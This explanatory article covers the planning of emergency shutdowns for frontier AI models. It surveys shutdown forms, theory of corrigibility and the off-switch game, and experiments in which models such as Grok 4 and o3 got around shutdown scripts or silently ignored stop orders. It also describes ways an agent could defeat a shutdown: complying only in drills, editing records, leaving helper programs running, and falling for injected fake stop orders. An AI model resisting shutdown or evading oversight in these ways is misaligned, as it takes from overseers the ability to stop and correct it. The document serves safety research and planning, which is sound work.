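# Planning the emergency shutdown of an AI model that may resist it

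## What does shutting down an AI model involve?

An emergency shutdown stops an AI model quickly to prevent or limit serious harm. It is mainly a concern for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in the summer of 2026, would require developers of advanced AI to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their products, according to Hall's Scientific American article *What even is an AI kill switch?* The phrase "kill switch" comes from factories, where one switch stops every machine on the floor. But a frontier model has no single switch, and in laboratory tests some models have interfered with attempts to turn them off. A developer writing a shutdown plan therefore has to decide whether to plan only for a model that malfunctions,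 or also for one that may work against the plan.

### One file, many copies

A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called the model weights. The file does nothing while it is just stored on a disk. Running the model to produce outputs or actions is called inference, and anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can do it.

An agent is a running copy of a model that takes actions with tools such as code, files or the web. Ordinary software connects the model to its tools. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous technologies, gives the example of a model asked to send an email. The model only outputs a request, and a separate program with access to the email account sends the message. Thousands of agents can run on one set of weights at once, and stopping one leaves the others running.

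The hardware is just as spread out. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which explains faults that degraded Claude in August and September 2025, describes models so large that the company splits each one across tens of chips or more. It uses three kinds of chip, from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and customers reach the models through Anthropic's own service, Amazon's cloud or Google's. When its engineers corrected one of the faults on 4 September, the correction took until 16 September to reach all of Anthropic's own platforms and Google's, and it had not yet reached Amazon's when the company published the postmortem. A shutdown order would presumably travel faster than a bug fix, but it would have to reach the same platforms.

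A shutdown may also have to reach copies of the model that nobody has listed. The Second Thoughts blog post *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?*, written when GPT-4 was OpenAI's leading model, describes a hypothetical case in which an engineer discovers that GPT-4 has "gone rogue". OpenAI would have had to switch off ChatGPT and several separate services for programmers. Microsoft ran its own GPT-4 services, and both companies probably had experimental copies that did not appear in any catalogue.

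Experts who call a cut-off easy and those who call it nearly impossible are often talking about different scales. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, told Hall that a local cut-off is probably trivial ("You literally unplug a cable") and that a global one is close to impossible. Control matters as much as scale, because once a developer has published a model's weights, or a thief has taken them, the developer can stop only the copies on machines it controls or can get someone else to turn off.

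### Four forms of shutdown

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) is still the most useful catalogue of options. It is a framework from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy for responding when a released model turns out to be dangerous. It covers models that people reach through a developer's interface and excludes open-weight models, because restrictions on those are largely unenforceable.

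Most of the measures in the catalogue fall short of shutdown because they leave the model running for at least some users. A developer can block particular users or admit only approved ones. It can cap how many requests the model accepts in an hour, filter the model's outputs, reduce how much text the model can take into account, or limit how far the model acts on its own. The developer can also forbid high-stakes uses or take away tools such as web browsing.

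Shutdown comes in four forms:

- Full market removal takes the model away from customers, sometimes along with earlier versions that may share the problem.
- Powering off disconnects the electricity to the part of the data centre where the model runs.
- Decommissioning destroys the model and the data or equipment that belong to it, by deletion or physically.
- A moratorium forbids redeployment until an independent review approves it.

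Market removal, powering off, decommissioning and a moratorium do different things, so a plan to "shut the model down" is ambiguous unless it specifies which to use. Market removal can leave the model running inside the company that developed it, and developers use their own models heavily. Powering off stops the copies running in one place but leaves the weights on disk there and elsewhere. Decommissioning is the only form that removes the weights, but it doesn't remove copies that nobody has found. A moratorium doesn't stop the model by itself, so it has to follow one of the others.

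On 12 June 2026, Anthropic carried out a large market removal of its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The US government had ordered it to bar foreign nationals from using them, which is a user-based restriction, the mildest kind in the catalogue. As Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

Shutting down a model is more disruptive than the alternatives. O'Brien and colleagues warn that it can break the applications customers have built on the model, and that in some industries people could die because of the interruption. They cite two early withdrawals. Microsoft pulled Tay, a chatbot that had turned abusive, after 16 hours, and Meta pulled Galactica, which produced false statements, after three days. Hardly anyone depended on either, so withdrawing them caused comparatively little disruption.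 O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will hesitate longer once many other businesses depend on a model. A later case supports this worry. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected to the recall of a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

### The six steps of a shutdown procedure

O'Brien and colleagues divide the response to an incident into four phases: preparation, monitoring, execution and follow-up. It helps to divide the shutdown itself further, because different people and machines carry out each part, and each can fail on its own. The table shows these parts for an invented but ordinary case, in which a shop's customer-service agent has begun to refund orders nobody placed.

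| Step | What happens | The refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A person or a monitoring program detects harm, or signs of it | An accountant sees more refunds than returned goods |
| Decide | Someone with the authority to do so judges that a stop is justified, and how wide it should be | The head of customer service rejects a cap on refunds as too weak and chooses a full stop |
| Order | The decision reaches those who can carry it out | She phones the engineer on duty |
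| Execute | They stop the running copies and cut their access | The engineer ends the agent's processes, revokes its access to the payment system and cancels the refunds in the queue |
| Confirm | Someone checks that the stop worked | The bank's own records show no new refunds |
| Keep off | Nobody and nothing restarts the model without approval | The engineer disables automatic restart until a repaired version passes its tests |

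The later steps of a shutdown are easy to leave out. Perez points out that an agent can leave behind scheduled tasks and instructions it has already sent, so its effects can continue after its process ends. The software that runs large online services also commonly restarts any program that stops, so it may start the agent again after a shutdown.

The steps take time even when nothing obstructs them. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what happened. Before the launch, some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but the company overrode them because the users in a trial liked it. The release finished on a Friday. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing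 instructions as a quick partial remedy. On Monday it began returning to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable. Anthropic's faults of 2025 were harder to spot. The earliest began on 5 August, and the company opened its investigation only late that month. Both cases concerned quality more than danger. A visible catastrophe would have brought a quicker response, but a harm that is hard to see might not.

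The removal of Fable 5 shows the order and execution steps under pressure. Anthropic received the government's directive at 5:21 pm Eastern time. A script run by Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, was sending the model a greeting about once a minute and stopped getting answers at 9:59 pm, four hours and 38 minutes after the directive arrived. Because Anthropic disputed the directive, this interval doesn't measure how fast the company could act in an emergency. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), officials had already telephoned at 1 pm to demand removal within 90 minutes, and Anthropic's executives kept arguing the case with them.

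Willison's script also independently confirmed that one customer's route to the model had closed. It could not show that no copy was running anywhere, which the confirm step would have to establish if the danger came from the model itself. The last step held for 18 days. The government lifted its controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a new filter against the misuse that prompted them. Anthropic restored its own services the next day, but access through other companies' clouds had not yet been restored.

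### Emergency stops in other industries

O'Brien and colleagues suggest modelling AI shutdown on emergency measures used in nuclear reactors, finance and lifts. A reactor's emergency stop is called a scram, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) glossary entry *Scram* defines as a sudden shutdown, usually by rapid insertion of control rods, that an automatic system or the operator can start. In pressurised water reactors, the rods are usually inserted within two to four seconds, according to the reference article *SCRAM*. Stock exchanges have circuit breakers that suspend trading after a steep fall in prices, and lifts have failsafes that act automatically when the power fails.

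AI developers can borrow much from this. With automatic triggers, a tired operator doesn't have to decide whether to shut down. If the machine is designed to enter a safe state when it loses power or signal, a broken wire will stop it. The nuclear industry also plans for cases where the shutdown itself fails. The NRC's *Anticipated transient without scram (ATWS)* describes an event in which the scram system fails when needed, and counts this among the worst-case accidents that often lead the regulator to act.

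These designs guard against faults and human error. A valve may stick, an operator may misread a dial, or nobody may act at all. Perez recounts that in February 2026, riders at a station near Boston walked past a man caught in an escalator for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he later died. The machine has no stake in whether it is stopped. A train, for example, resists its brakes only with momentum. The exchange is a partial exception because traders care whether trading halts and may rush to sell before it does, but the halt runs on the exchange's computers, which traders cannot access.

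People have attacked safety systems on purpose. In 2017 investigators found malware, later named Triton, in a Saudi petrochemical plant. Its makers had built it to reprogram the controllers that bring the plant to a safe state, and it was discovered only because it accidentally shut the plant down. This is probably the closest industrial parallel to a model that resists shutdown, although the adversary was a group of people rather than the plant itself.

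### When the thing being stopped can act

According to Perez, a sufficiently capable agent could work out how its shutdown mechanism works and then act to defeat it. Repeated testing would then be a less reliable way to judge whether a shutdown will work. An engineer can test a shutdown valve a thousand times to estimate how often it sticks, because the valve behaves the same way in a test as in an emergency, but a model that recognises a drill might comply only during the drill. Evidence that the agent has stopped also becomes less dependable. If the shop's refund agent could edit the payment records, the accountant might notice nothing, and checking those records would wrongly show that the agent had stopped.

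A model's ability to resist shutdown is limited because the model is separate from the program that runs it. A model can write that it refuses to stop, but the refusal has no effect unless some program carries out what it writes. An operator who can end that program, or revoke its access, does not need the model's agreement. Resistance becomes a practical problem when the agent's tools and permissions let it interfere with the shutdown procedure, or when the procedure consists of asking the agent to stop.

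Shutdown resistance is behaviour by a model that prevents, delays or undoes its shutdown, whatever the cause. One possible explanation is self-preservation, which means acting to keep oneself running, either as a goal or as a means to another goal, but there are more mundane explanations. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into recorded sessions of agents at work and recorded how seven models responded. The models complied in most cases. When they did not, the reasons they gave included that the request was suspicious, that the task came first and that the work was nearly done. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, was warned that its budget was almost spent and explicitly told to stop, but it treated the warning as a reason to apply its fix quickly. These responses can be explained without a wish to survive, but they do not rule one out. On one set of programming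 tasks, about half of the non-compliant responses gave no reason, and the researchers say that the reasons models state do not establish their motives.

A planner can do most of the planning without knowing why an agent resists shutdown. If an agent deletes the script that would have stopped it, the operator needs another way to stop it, whether the agent wanted to survive or only to finish a spreadsheet. Engineers can also observe, test for and block behaviour, which no one can currently do with motives.

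The causes of resistance matter when the developer tries to make it rarer. Biyani and colleagues let the models check a digital signature on each request, which should help a model that doubts who sent it. Non-compliance was generally lower with the check than without it. In recorded sessions from real software developers, models with the check failed to comply in 1.4% of responses, and in about three-fifths of those the model had already verified that the request was genuine.

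## Why might a model resist being shut down?

The oldest explanation of shutdown resistance is that staying on helps with almost any goal. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, illustrates this with a robot sent to fetch coffee. As Hastings-Woodhouse (2024) retells the example in *Could we switch off a dangerous AI?*, the robot disables its off switch so that nothing can interfere with the errand. It only has to act in whatever way makes the coffee most likely to arrive, and need not be conscious or fear death. "Want" and "goal" are shorthand here for such behaviour, as when people say that a chess program wants to win.

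### Self-preservation as a means to an end

At a conference of AI researchers in March 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro explained why a robot built to play chess might resist being turned off. A robot that is off plays no more games, so any action that lets this happen scores very low by the robot's own standard. In the transcript, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he predicted that unless its designers were very careful, the robot would try to stop people from unplugging it and would break into other machines to copy itself. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he added that such a system has reason to spread its copies across different places, because losing one of many is less of a setback. He called these tendencies drives, and expected systems to act on them unless something in their design explicitly counteracts them.

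The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its general form and its usual name, instrumental convergence. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is a means to it. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued that a few instrumental goals serve so many final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. For self-preservation, the argument runs as follows:

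1. The agent has a final goal that extends some way into the future.
2. In many situations, it can do more for that goal if it is still running later.
3. It therefore has a reason to keep running, even if it places no value on its own survival.
4. The more intelligent the agent, the more likely it is to recognise this reason and act on it.
5. All this holds for a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to try to keep running, and avoiding shutdown is one way to do so.

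The argument doesn't cover every agent. An agent with ten minutes of work left has a reason to keep running only for those ten minutes. An agent that has no information about its off switch, or can't reach it, won't interfere with it. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind. MuZero has no information about shutdown and no way to prevent it, so its goals make no difference. Today's language models, however, have learned a lot from their training text about how AI systems run and stop, and developers give them tools that might let them interfere.

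Bostrom also thought that survival might matter less to software than to people. A program that can copy itself exactly loses little when one copy stops, as long as something with the same goals carries on. Preserving its goals may be the more basic aim. If so, a model might accept having a single process stopped but resist being retrained, or being decommissioned in a way that destroys every copy of its weights.

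The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow has challenged the claim that almost any goal would give an agent a reason to avoid shutdown. In *Instrumental Divergence*, he used decision theory, the formal study of choice, to examine what an agent with randomly selected desires would tend to do. He found a bias towards choices that leave less to chance and another towards keeping its present desires, as Bostrom had expected. But he found none towards most of the other means on Bostrom's list, including survival. This weakens the argument that agents in general would resist shutdown. It matters less for the agents that companies build, because developers don't pick goals at random. They train agents to finish long tasks, which an agent can't do if it is shut down partway through.

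### What a corrigible agent would do

Corrigibility is a system's disposition to accept correction and shutdown by the people responsible for it. Nate Soares and colleagues set out four conditions for it in 2015, which Thorstad (2026) lists in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. A corrigible agent:

- tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off
- does not try to manipulate or deceive them
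- tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break
- preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down as the system changes.

The list includes more than "stops when told" because an agent could stop on command and still defeat a shutdown. It could hide the damage it is doing so that nobody gives the command, or set up a helper program that ignores the command and continues the damage after the agent stops.

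Thornley has a narrower target, an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, neither prevents nor causes the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The agent mustn't cause the pressing, because one that preferred to be off could misbehave until someone stopped it. The demand for competence makes the problem hard, since a program that does nothing is easy to shut down but useless.

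### The off-switch game

Soares and colleagues tried to adjust an agent's goal so that it would let people switch it off. According to *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), their best result was an agent indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. An indifferent agent has no reason to resist, but it also has no reason to keep the switch working. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues looked for conditions in which an agent would have a reason to keep it working.

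In the game, a robot whose only aim is to benefit a human is considering an action, but doesn't know how much good the action will do. The robot can act at once without consulting the human, switch itself off, or defer by announcing its plan and waiting for the human to either let it proceed or switch it off.

Suppose the robot believes that the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4.

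- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Deferring to a human who never errs is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the human allows the action if it is good and stops it if it is bad.

Deferring beats the next best option by 4. The robot keeps its off switch because the human's decision carries information that the robot lacks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the human makes no mistakes, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and it is better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

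But people make mistakes. Suppose the human chooses wrongly with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. A good action then goes ahead with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10 × *e* = 6 − 10*e*. If the human errs one time in ten, deferring is worth 5, compared with 2 for acting at once. At *e* = 0.4, both are worth 2, so the robot no longer has an incentive to defer. Above that rate, a robot that cares only about the human's good does better, by its own estimate, if it disables the switch.

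Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a milder model of error, in which the human makes mistakes mostly when little is at stake, but the trade-off is similar. Their example is a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch, because the car can determine what it should do and the toddler can't.

A robot that is certain of the payoff also loses the incentive. The table repeats the calculation for a robot that is increasingly sure its action is good.

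| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring | Human error rate at which the incentive disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 − 10*e* | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 − 10*e* | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 − 10*e* | 1% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 − 10*e* | 0% |

With these payoffs, the robot defers only while the human's error rate is below the robot's own estimate of its chance of being wrong. A robot that is certain it is right gains nothing by deferring to a human who never errs, and loses by deferring to one who sometimes errs. An off switch matters most when the robot is certain but mistaken, yet such a robot will bypass the human just as readily as one that is certain and correct.

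Designers can't fix shutdown resistance by making the robot as uncertain as possible about what its user wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot that is more uncertain than the evidence warrants produces less value for its user, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

Later work has changed the assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any pattern of belief and human error, and reduces the robot's choice to five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms that when the human is imperfectly rational, a robot without uncertainty will disable its switch. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the human and the AI each know things that the other doesn't, and giving either of them more information can make the AI defer more or less. A developer therefore can't assume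 that better-informed overseers will make an AI more willing to stop.

The game's most important assumption is that the robot wants what is good for the human. Nobody can yet confirm that a frontier model does. If a robot had some other goal, the human's decision to press the switch would give it no evidence about whether its plan would work, so it would avoid being shut down if it could. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that in their model the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. If it had other sources, the robot might disable the switch, find out what it needs to know, and then decide for itself.

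### Thornley's theorem

Thornley doesn't assume that an agent shares its developers' aims. He asks what follows if it merely has preferences and acts on them sensibly. He imagines a moment when the agent can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to get them to press it. Its choice affects only the probability that someone presses the button. He then makes six assumptions about the agent, which in plain words are:

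- Its preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else is on offer.
- Its preferences are consistent. If it ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C.
- It would rather have a higher chance of the outcome it prefers.
- If it rates two outcomes as equal, it doesn't care how probability is divided between them.
- It thinks at least one step ahead.
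- It doesn't mind tampering with the button as such, and cares only about what follows.

Thornley proves that under these assumptions, an agent that prefers to stay on will reliably try to keep the shutdown button from being pressed, and one that prefers to be off will reliably try to get it pressed. Suppose an agent that prefers to stay on expects a 50% chance of shutdown if it does nothing and a 10% chance if it interferes. It will interfere, because doing so makes shutdown less likely and has no downside for the agent.

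This is close to common sense. The theorem is useful mainly because it gives developers a list of six assumptions. To be sure an agent with such a preference will leave the button alone, a developer has to be sure the agent violates at least one of them.

An agent with no preference about the shutdown button would also leave it alone, but Thornley argues that a useful agent will rarely be neutral. He considers an agent that discovers facts and prefers more of them to fewer. It may discover between zero and five facts in either a short run or a long one, which gives 36 ways to pair a short run with a long run. Thornley assumes that the agent can compare any two prospects, so that having no preference between them means rating them equal. Each short run can then tie with at most one long run, because one fact more or less would break the tie. The agent can therefore be neutral about at most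 six pairs. In at least 30 pairs it prefers one run to the other, which gives it a reason to care about the button.

The fact-finder might tamper with its shutdown button even if it had to give up some facts to do so. Suppose it is patient enough to give up 50 facts now for 101 facts later. Thornley shows that it would also give up 50 facts now to prevent a shutdown that would make it lose 101 later. The more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice to control the button, and an impatient agent is of little use for long projects.

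The assumption about tampering seems the easiest to break, since developers could train an agent to dislike tampering. But Thornley warns that the agent might learn to avoid only the particular tricks its trainers penalised, and not the many others, such as misleading arguments, threats, decoy buttons and help from other agents. Its dislike might also be too weak to stop it from tampering when an unusually large opportunity comes along. He wrote in 2024 that nobody understood AI systems well enough to rule out either problem.

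### Thorstad's objections

David Thorstad, also a philosopher, thinks these arguments need more premises than their supporters have defended. He asks whether the theory gives good reason to expect the worst case, in which an agent resists a request to stop actions that would lead to human extinction or something comparably bad.

He objects that the instrumental argument considers one goal at a time. An agent may have many goals, possibly including respect for people's wishes. Staying on might help it finish a report but conflict with its aim of doing what its user asks. Since survival may serve one goal but not the whole set, the argument needs a further premise about what else the agent values and how strongly. That premise is harder to defend when a catastrophe is at stake, because a catastrophe would badly set back many goals, and an agent that gives real weight to human welfare has a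 strong reason not to cause one.

Thorstad objects that Thornley's theorem describes what an agent prefers when nobody has asked it to stop, and argues that a request can change that preference. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting it picks up on a walk than not, but would rather drop it once told to. A request can have this effect in two ways. First, it is evidence that something is wrong, so the agent should raise its estimate of the harm it might do by carrying on. Second, tampering after a request is disobedience, which an agent that respects people's wishes will dislike for its own sake. An agent with this dislike violates Thornley's assumption about tampering.

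Thorstad also criticises a 2023 argument by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar about how trained agents behave in unfamiliar situations. They assume that training determines an agent's behaviour only in the situations it covered, and that all sets of values compatible with good performance in training are equally likely. For each set that favours shutting down in a new situation, they can construct several that favour staying on, so they conclude that the agent will probably stay on. Thorstad replies that a person who has learned not to steal won't take an unattended albino snake, even if nobody ever mentioned snakes. Language models also apply what they have learned to new cases, though imperfectly, so he finds the assumption of equal likelihood implausible.

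Thornley doesn't seem to have published a reply, but his 2024 paper is relevant. The reluctance to disobey that Thorstad describes would have to be general and strong enough to hold in an emergency, and Thornley doubted that developers could confirm those two properties. Thorstad answers with the example of his dog, which doesn't always do what he wants but "will not eat me". He argues that an agent can likewise fall well short of perfect obedience without ignoring an urgent warning of catastrophe.

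Thorstad's point about evidence relies on the same reasoning as the off-switch game, so it works only for an agent that thinks the person asking it to shut down is more likely to be right than it is. An agent that is confident in its plan will learn little from the request. His other point, about respect for people's wishes, is weaker before any request arrives, because an agent that obeys every order to stop may still prefer not to receive one. It could hide what it is doing so that nobody has a reason to shut it down.

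Thorstad makes the stronger theoretical argument about extinction. None of the formal results shows that an agent is likely to resist shutdown when its actions would be catastrophic, unless one adds unproven assumptions about its values. But a shutdown procedure also has to work in much smaller emergencies, and Thorstad accepts that experiments give some support to the claim that some leading models resist shutdown in some situations.

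### Explanations that need no lasting goal

A model might also fail to stop because of how developers trained it, the text it was given or how someone worded its instructions. None of these explanations requires the model to value its own survival, even as a means to another goal.

Developers train agents partly by trial and error, and reward attempts that complete the task. If few of those attempts include an order to stop, the agent may learn to keep working when told to stop. Thorstad mentions the worry that current training includes little experience of shutdown requests. Hastings-Woodhouse argues from the same kind of training that an agent must be strongly goal-directed to complete long tasks reliably, and that resistance to shutdown follows from this. If the resistance were only a habit of finishing tasks, it would end when the task did, but an agent with a lasting goal might still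 resist afterward.

A model might also resist shutdown because it is imitating fiction. Language models first learn by predicting text that people have written, including decades of science fiction. In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the computer HAL kills most of a spaceship's crew after discovering that two of them may disconnect it. If a model's instructions resemble a scene like that, the model may continue the scene by resisting shutdown.

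Finally, the instructions may be ambiguous. An agent may be told both to finish its work and to allow a shutdown, without being told which takes priority. It may also have good reason to doubt that a stop order is genuine, because attackers hide commands in the web pages and files that agents read (prompt injection). Biyani and colleagues planted 32 fake stop orders in the data that each model read during a set of command-line tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of them and Fable 5 obeyed one. But when Fable 5 could not check who had sent an order, it also failed to comply with 23% of genuine stop orders on the same tasks. With a signature check, it complied with all of them.

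These explanations predict resistance in different circumstances:

| Explanation | When resistance should appear | What should reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation as a means | When shutdown would set back a lasting goal and the model sees a workable way to avoid it; more often in more capable models | Assurance that the goal will be met anyway, or no prospect of success |
| Habit of finishing tasks | While work is unfinished, perhaps most of all near the end | Completing or cancelling the task |
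| Imitation of stories | When the situation resembles fiction about a threatened machine | A mundane setting with the same stakes |
| Ambiguous or doubtful instructions | When instructions conflict or the sender is unknown | Clear priorities and a way to verify the sender |

Some findings by Biyani and colleagues are consistent with the idea that models resist shutdown because they have a habit of finishing tasks. On one set of programming tasks, non-compliance rose from 0.3% for requests to stop made early in the session to 1.2% for those made near the end, when more models answered that they had nearly finished. In all three sets of tasks, models were most likely to stop when they were told that the task had been cancelled. But a cancelled task leaves an agent with no goal to protect, so this result also follows from the instrumental argument.

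Other findings suggest that models sometimes resist because they doubt the sender. On the command-line tasks, Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply with 21.6% of the earliest requests and 2.9% of the latest, largely because it treated fewer of the later ones as suspicious. But doubt can't explain every case. Kimi K3 once verified that a request was genuine and still postponed the shutdown because it had finished a repair but not yet submitted it.

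Tests of this kind could easily miss strategic self-preservation. In the two sets of benchmark tasks, Biyani and colleagues didn't carry out the commands that the models proposed, so resistance could achieve nothing. A model that resisted only when it expected to succeed might comply in every such test. Low rates of non-compliance are therefore evidence that models rarely resist out of habit or confusion, but much weaker evidence that they wouldn't plan to resist.

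The explanations can also combine. An agent that works on one project for a week, and has learned in training to get past whatever blocks its progress, may treat a shutdown as another obstacle. If it can plan a way around an expired password, it may be able to do the same for a shutdown.

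## What have models done in tests that threatened them with shutdown?

Most of the evidence on shutdown resistance comes from experiments in which researchers give a model a task and then threaten to stop it. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports the most extensive of these, with more than 100,000 trials across thirteen language models. Each model worked through a list of simple maths problems in an isolated computing environment, entering a command to fetch each new problem. Partway through, the model was warned that the next use of the command would run a script that shuts the machine down. To comply, it only had to enter the command again and accept that it would not finish. The researchers counted it as resisting if it got around the script and answered later problems.

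The most capable models in the study were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, all from 2025. They resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials when their instructions did not tell them to allow it, according to Thorstad. He doesn't find this surprising, because the researchers asked the models to complete a task and gave them no reason to see the shutdown as more than an interruption.

When the user's prompt told the models to comply with a shutdown, GPT-5 never resisted and o3 resisted in 2% of trials, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72%. Telling Grok 4 to allow the shutdown even if that interfered with its task reduced the rate only to 67%. The rate fell to 2% when the prompt added that allowing the shutdown should take priority over "literally any other instruction".

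Schlatter and colleagues also moved the instruction into the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model before the user writes anything. The models were consistently less likely to obey it there, even though developers generally train models to give the system prompt more weight than the user's messages. The highest rate of resistance despite an explicit instruction not to interfere was 97%, probably in a trial with the instruction in the system prompt, since the figure is well above Grok 4's 72%. The drop in obedience matters because a developer who wants every copy of a model to accept shutdown would naturally put the rule in the system prompt.

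The set-up is artificial because the model triggers its own shutdown by asking for the next problem, and because it can edit the script that shuts it down. A developer who kept that script where the model couldn't edit it would not see this particular behaviour. The result is therefore evidence about what models attempt when they have the opportunity.

### Whether clearer instructions are enough

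Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind rebuilt the test in 2025. They suspected that the models were unsure whether solving the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. In their prompt, they told the models that allowing the shutdown took priority and that they could comply by continuing to ask for the next problem. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then complied in all 1,000 runs, and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini each complied in all 500 of theirs.

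Thorstad recounts that they also tried to provoke a fear of replacement by telling the models that they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system, but the models still complied. A model that valued its own survival above its instructions should have resisted. In a further version, the order to shut down came only after the model had handed in its answers, and all three models complied every time. We would expect this if the models had resisted in earlier tests in order to finish the task.

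In December 2025, a participant in a one-week project run by BlueDot, which teaches AI safety, independently repeated the test on o4-mini with 100 runs for each wording and got similar results. The model resisted in about 15% of runs with the original instruction in the system prompt, compared with 23.4% in the original study. It never resisted with DeepMind's wording.

A model that never resists shutdown in a set of test runs may still resist at a low rate. If it resists with probability *p* in each run, the chance of seeing no resistance in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which stays above 5% as long as *p* is below roughly 3/*n*. At 95% confidence, a hundred runs without resistance therefore rule out rates above about 3%, and a thousand rule out rates above about 0.3%. If a developer has 10,000 agents running, about 30 could still resist at a rate of 0.3%.

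The two teams disagree less about the cause than their results suggest. Schlatter and colleagues name incomplete tasks as the cause in the title of their paper. It is unclear whether a developer can rely on the wording of instructions to prevent resistance. DeepMind's wording worked on all three models it was tried on, but these did not include Grok 4, which had resisted the most. A developer also has to foresee the conflict between finishing a task and stopping in order to write an instruction that resolves it.

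Thorstad gives four reasons not to infer from the study that models would resist shutdown during a catastrophe:

- The models' work could not have caused a catastrophe or any significant harm.
- The evidence comes from one study of one task.
- Most of the stubborn resistance came from Grok 4, which other researchers already considered unusually risky.
- Clearer instructions removed the behaviour in three leading models.

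The first reason is sound. A model doing sums has no evidence that continuing would hurt anyone, so the study can't show what it would do if it had such evidence. The point about Grok 4 is weaker because it holds only when the prompt tells the models to allow a shutdown. Without that instruction, three models from two companies resisted in nearly every trial. The objection that the evidence comes from a single task was fair when Thorstad wrote in June 2026, but researchers have since tested stop orders on many more tasks.

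### Stop orders during ordinary work

In October 2026, Biyani and colleagues published the results of 63,000 trials, which tested six differently worded stop orders at ten points in each of 150 tasks and recorded work sessions. The models could check each order's signature in these trials, but not in a smaller set of runs that collected 300 responses per model on each of two sets of tasks. The table shows the percentage of responses in which each model failed to comply.

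| Model | Programming tasks, with check | Programming tasks, no check | Command-line tasks, with check | Command-line tasks, no check | Real developers' sessions, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9 | 8.7 | 11.7 | 47.5 | 6.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 16.0 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 1.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3 | 11.0 | 3.9 | 29.1 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6 | 6.7 | 1.1 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 7.3 | 0 |
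| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3.7 | 0 |
| Fable 5 | 0.1 | 3.7 | 0 | 23.0 | 0 |

With the check, the four models from Google, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic almost always complied. They resisted far less often than models did in the maths test. This doesn't show that models have improved, because the maths test gave each model a way to defeat its shutdown, while this one mainly required a decision.

A low average failure rate can also hide a higher rate for a particular model and kind of order. In the developers' sessions, Qwen failed to comply with 18.2% of the plainest orders, which asked it to stop now. Kimi failed to comply with 7.4% of orders that cited an outage in a live system, the wording closest to an emergency.

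Models that kept going without the check usually did so silently. In 385 of the 502 non-compliant responses in those runs, the agent carried on with its task without refusing or asking for a delay. An operator who watched only for refusals would have missed those responses.

Without the check, the wording of the order greatly affected how often it failed. A warning that the agent had nearly used up its budget, followed by an order to stop, failed in 20.6% of the programming trials and 31.1% of the command-line trials. A message that a human overseer had requested an emergency halt failed in only 0.9% and 3.1%. An attacker can copy the more effective wording. The 32 fake orders planted in the agents' data used the same message, and Grok 4.6 obeyed 15 of them, while GPT-5.6 Sol obeyed 12.

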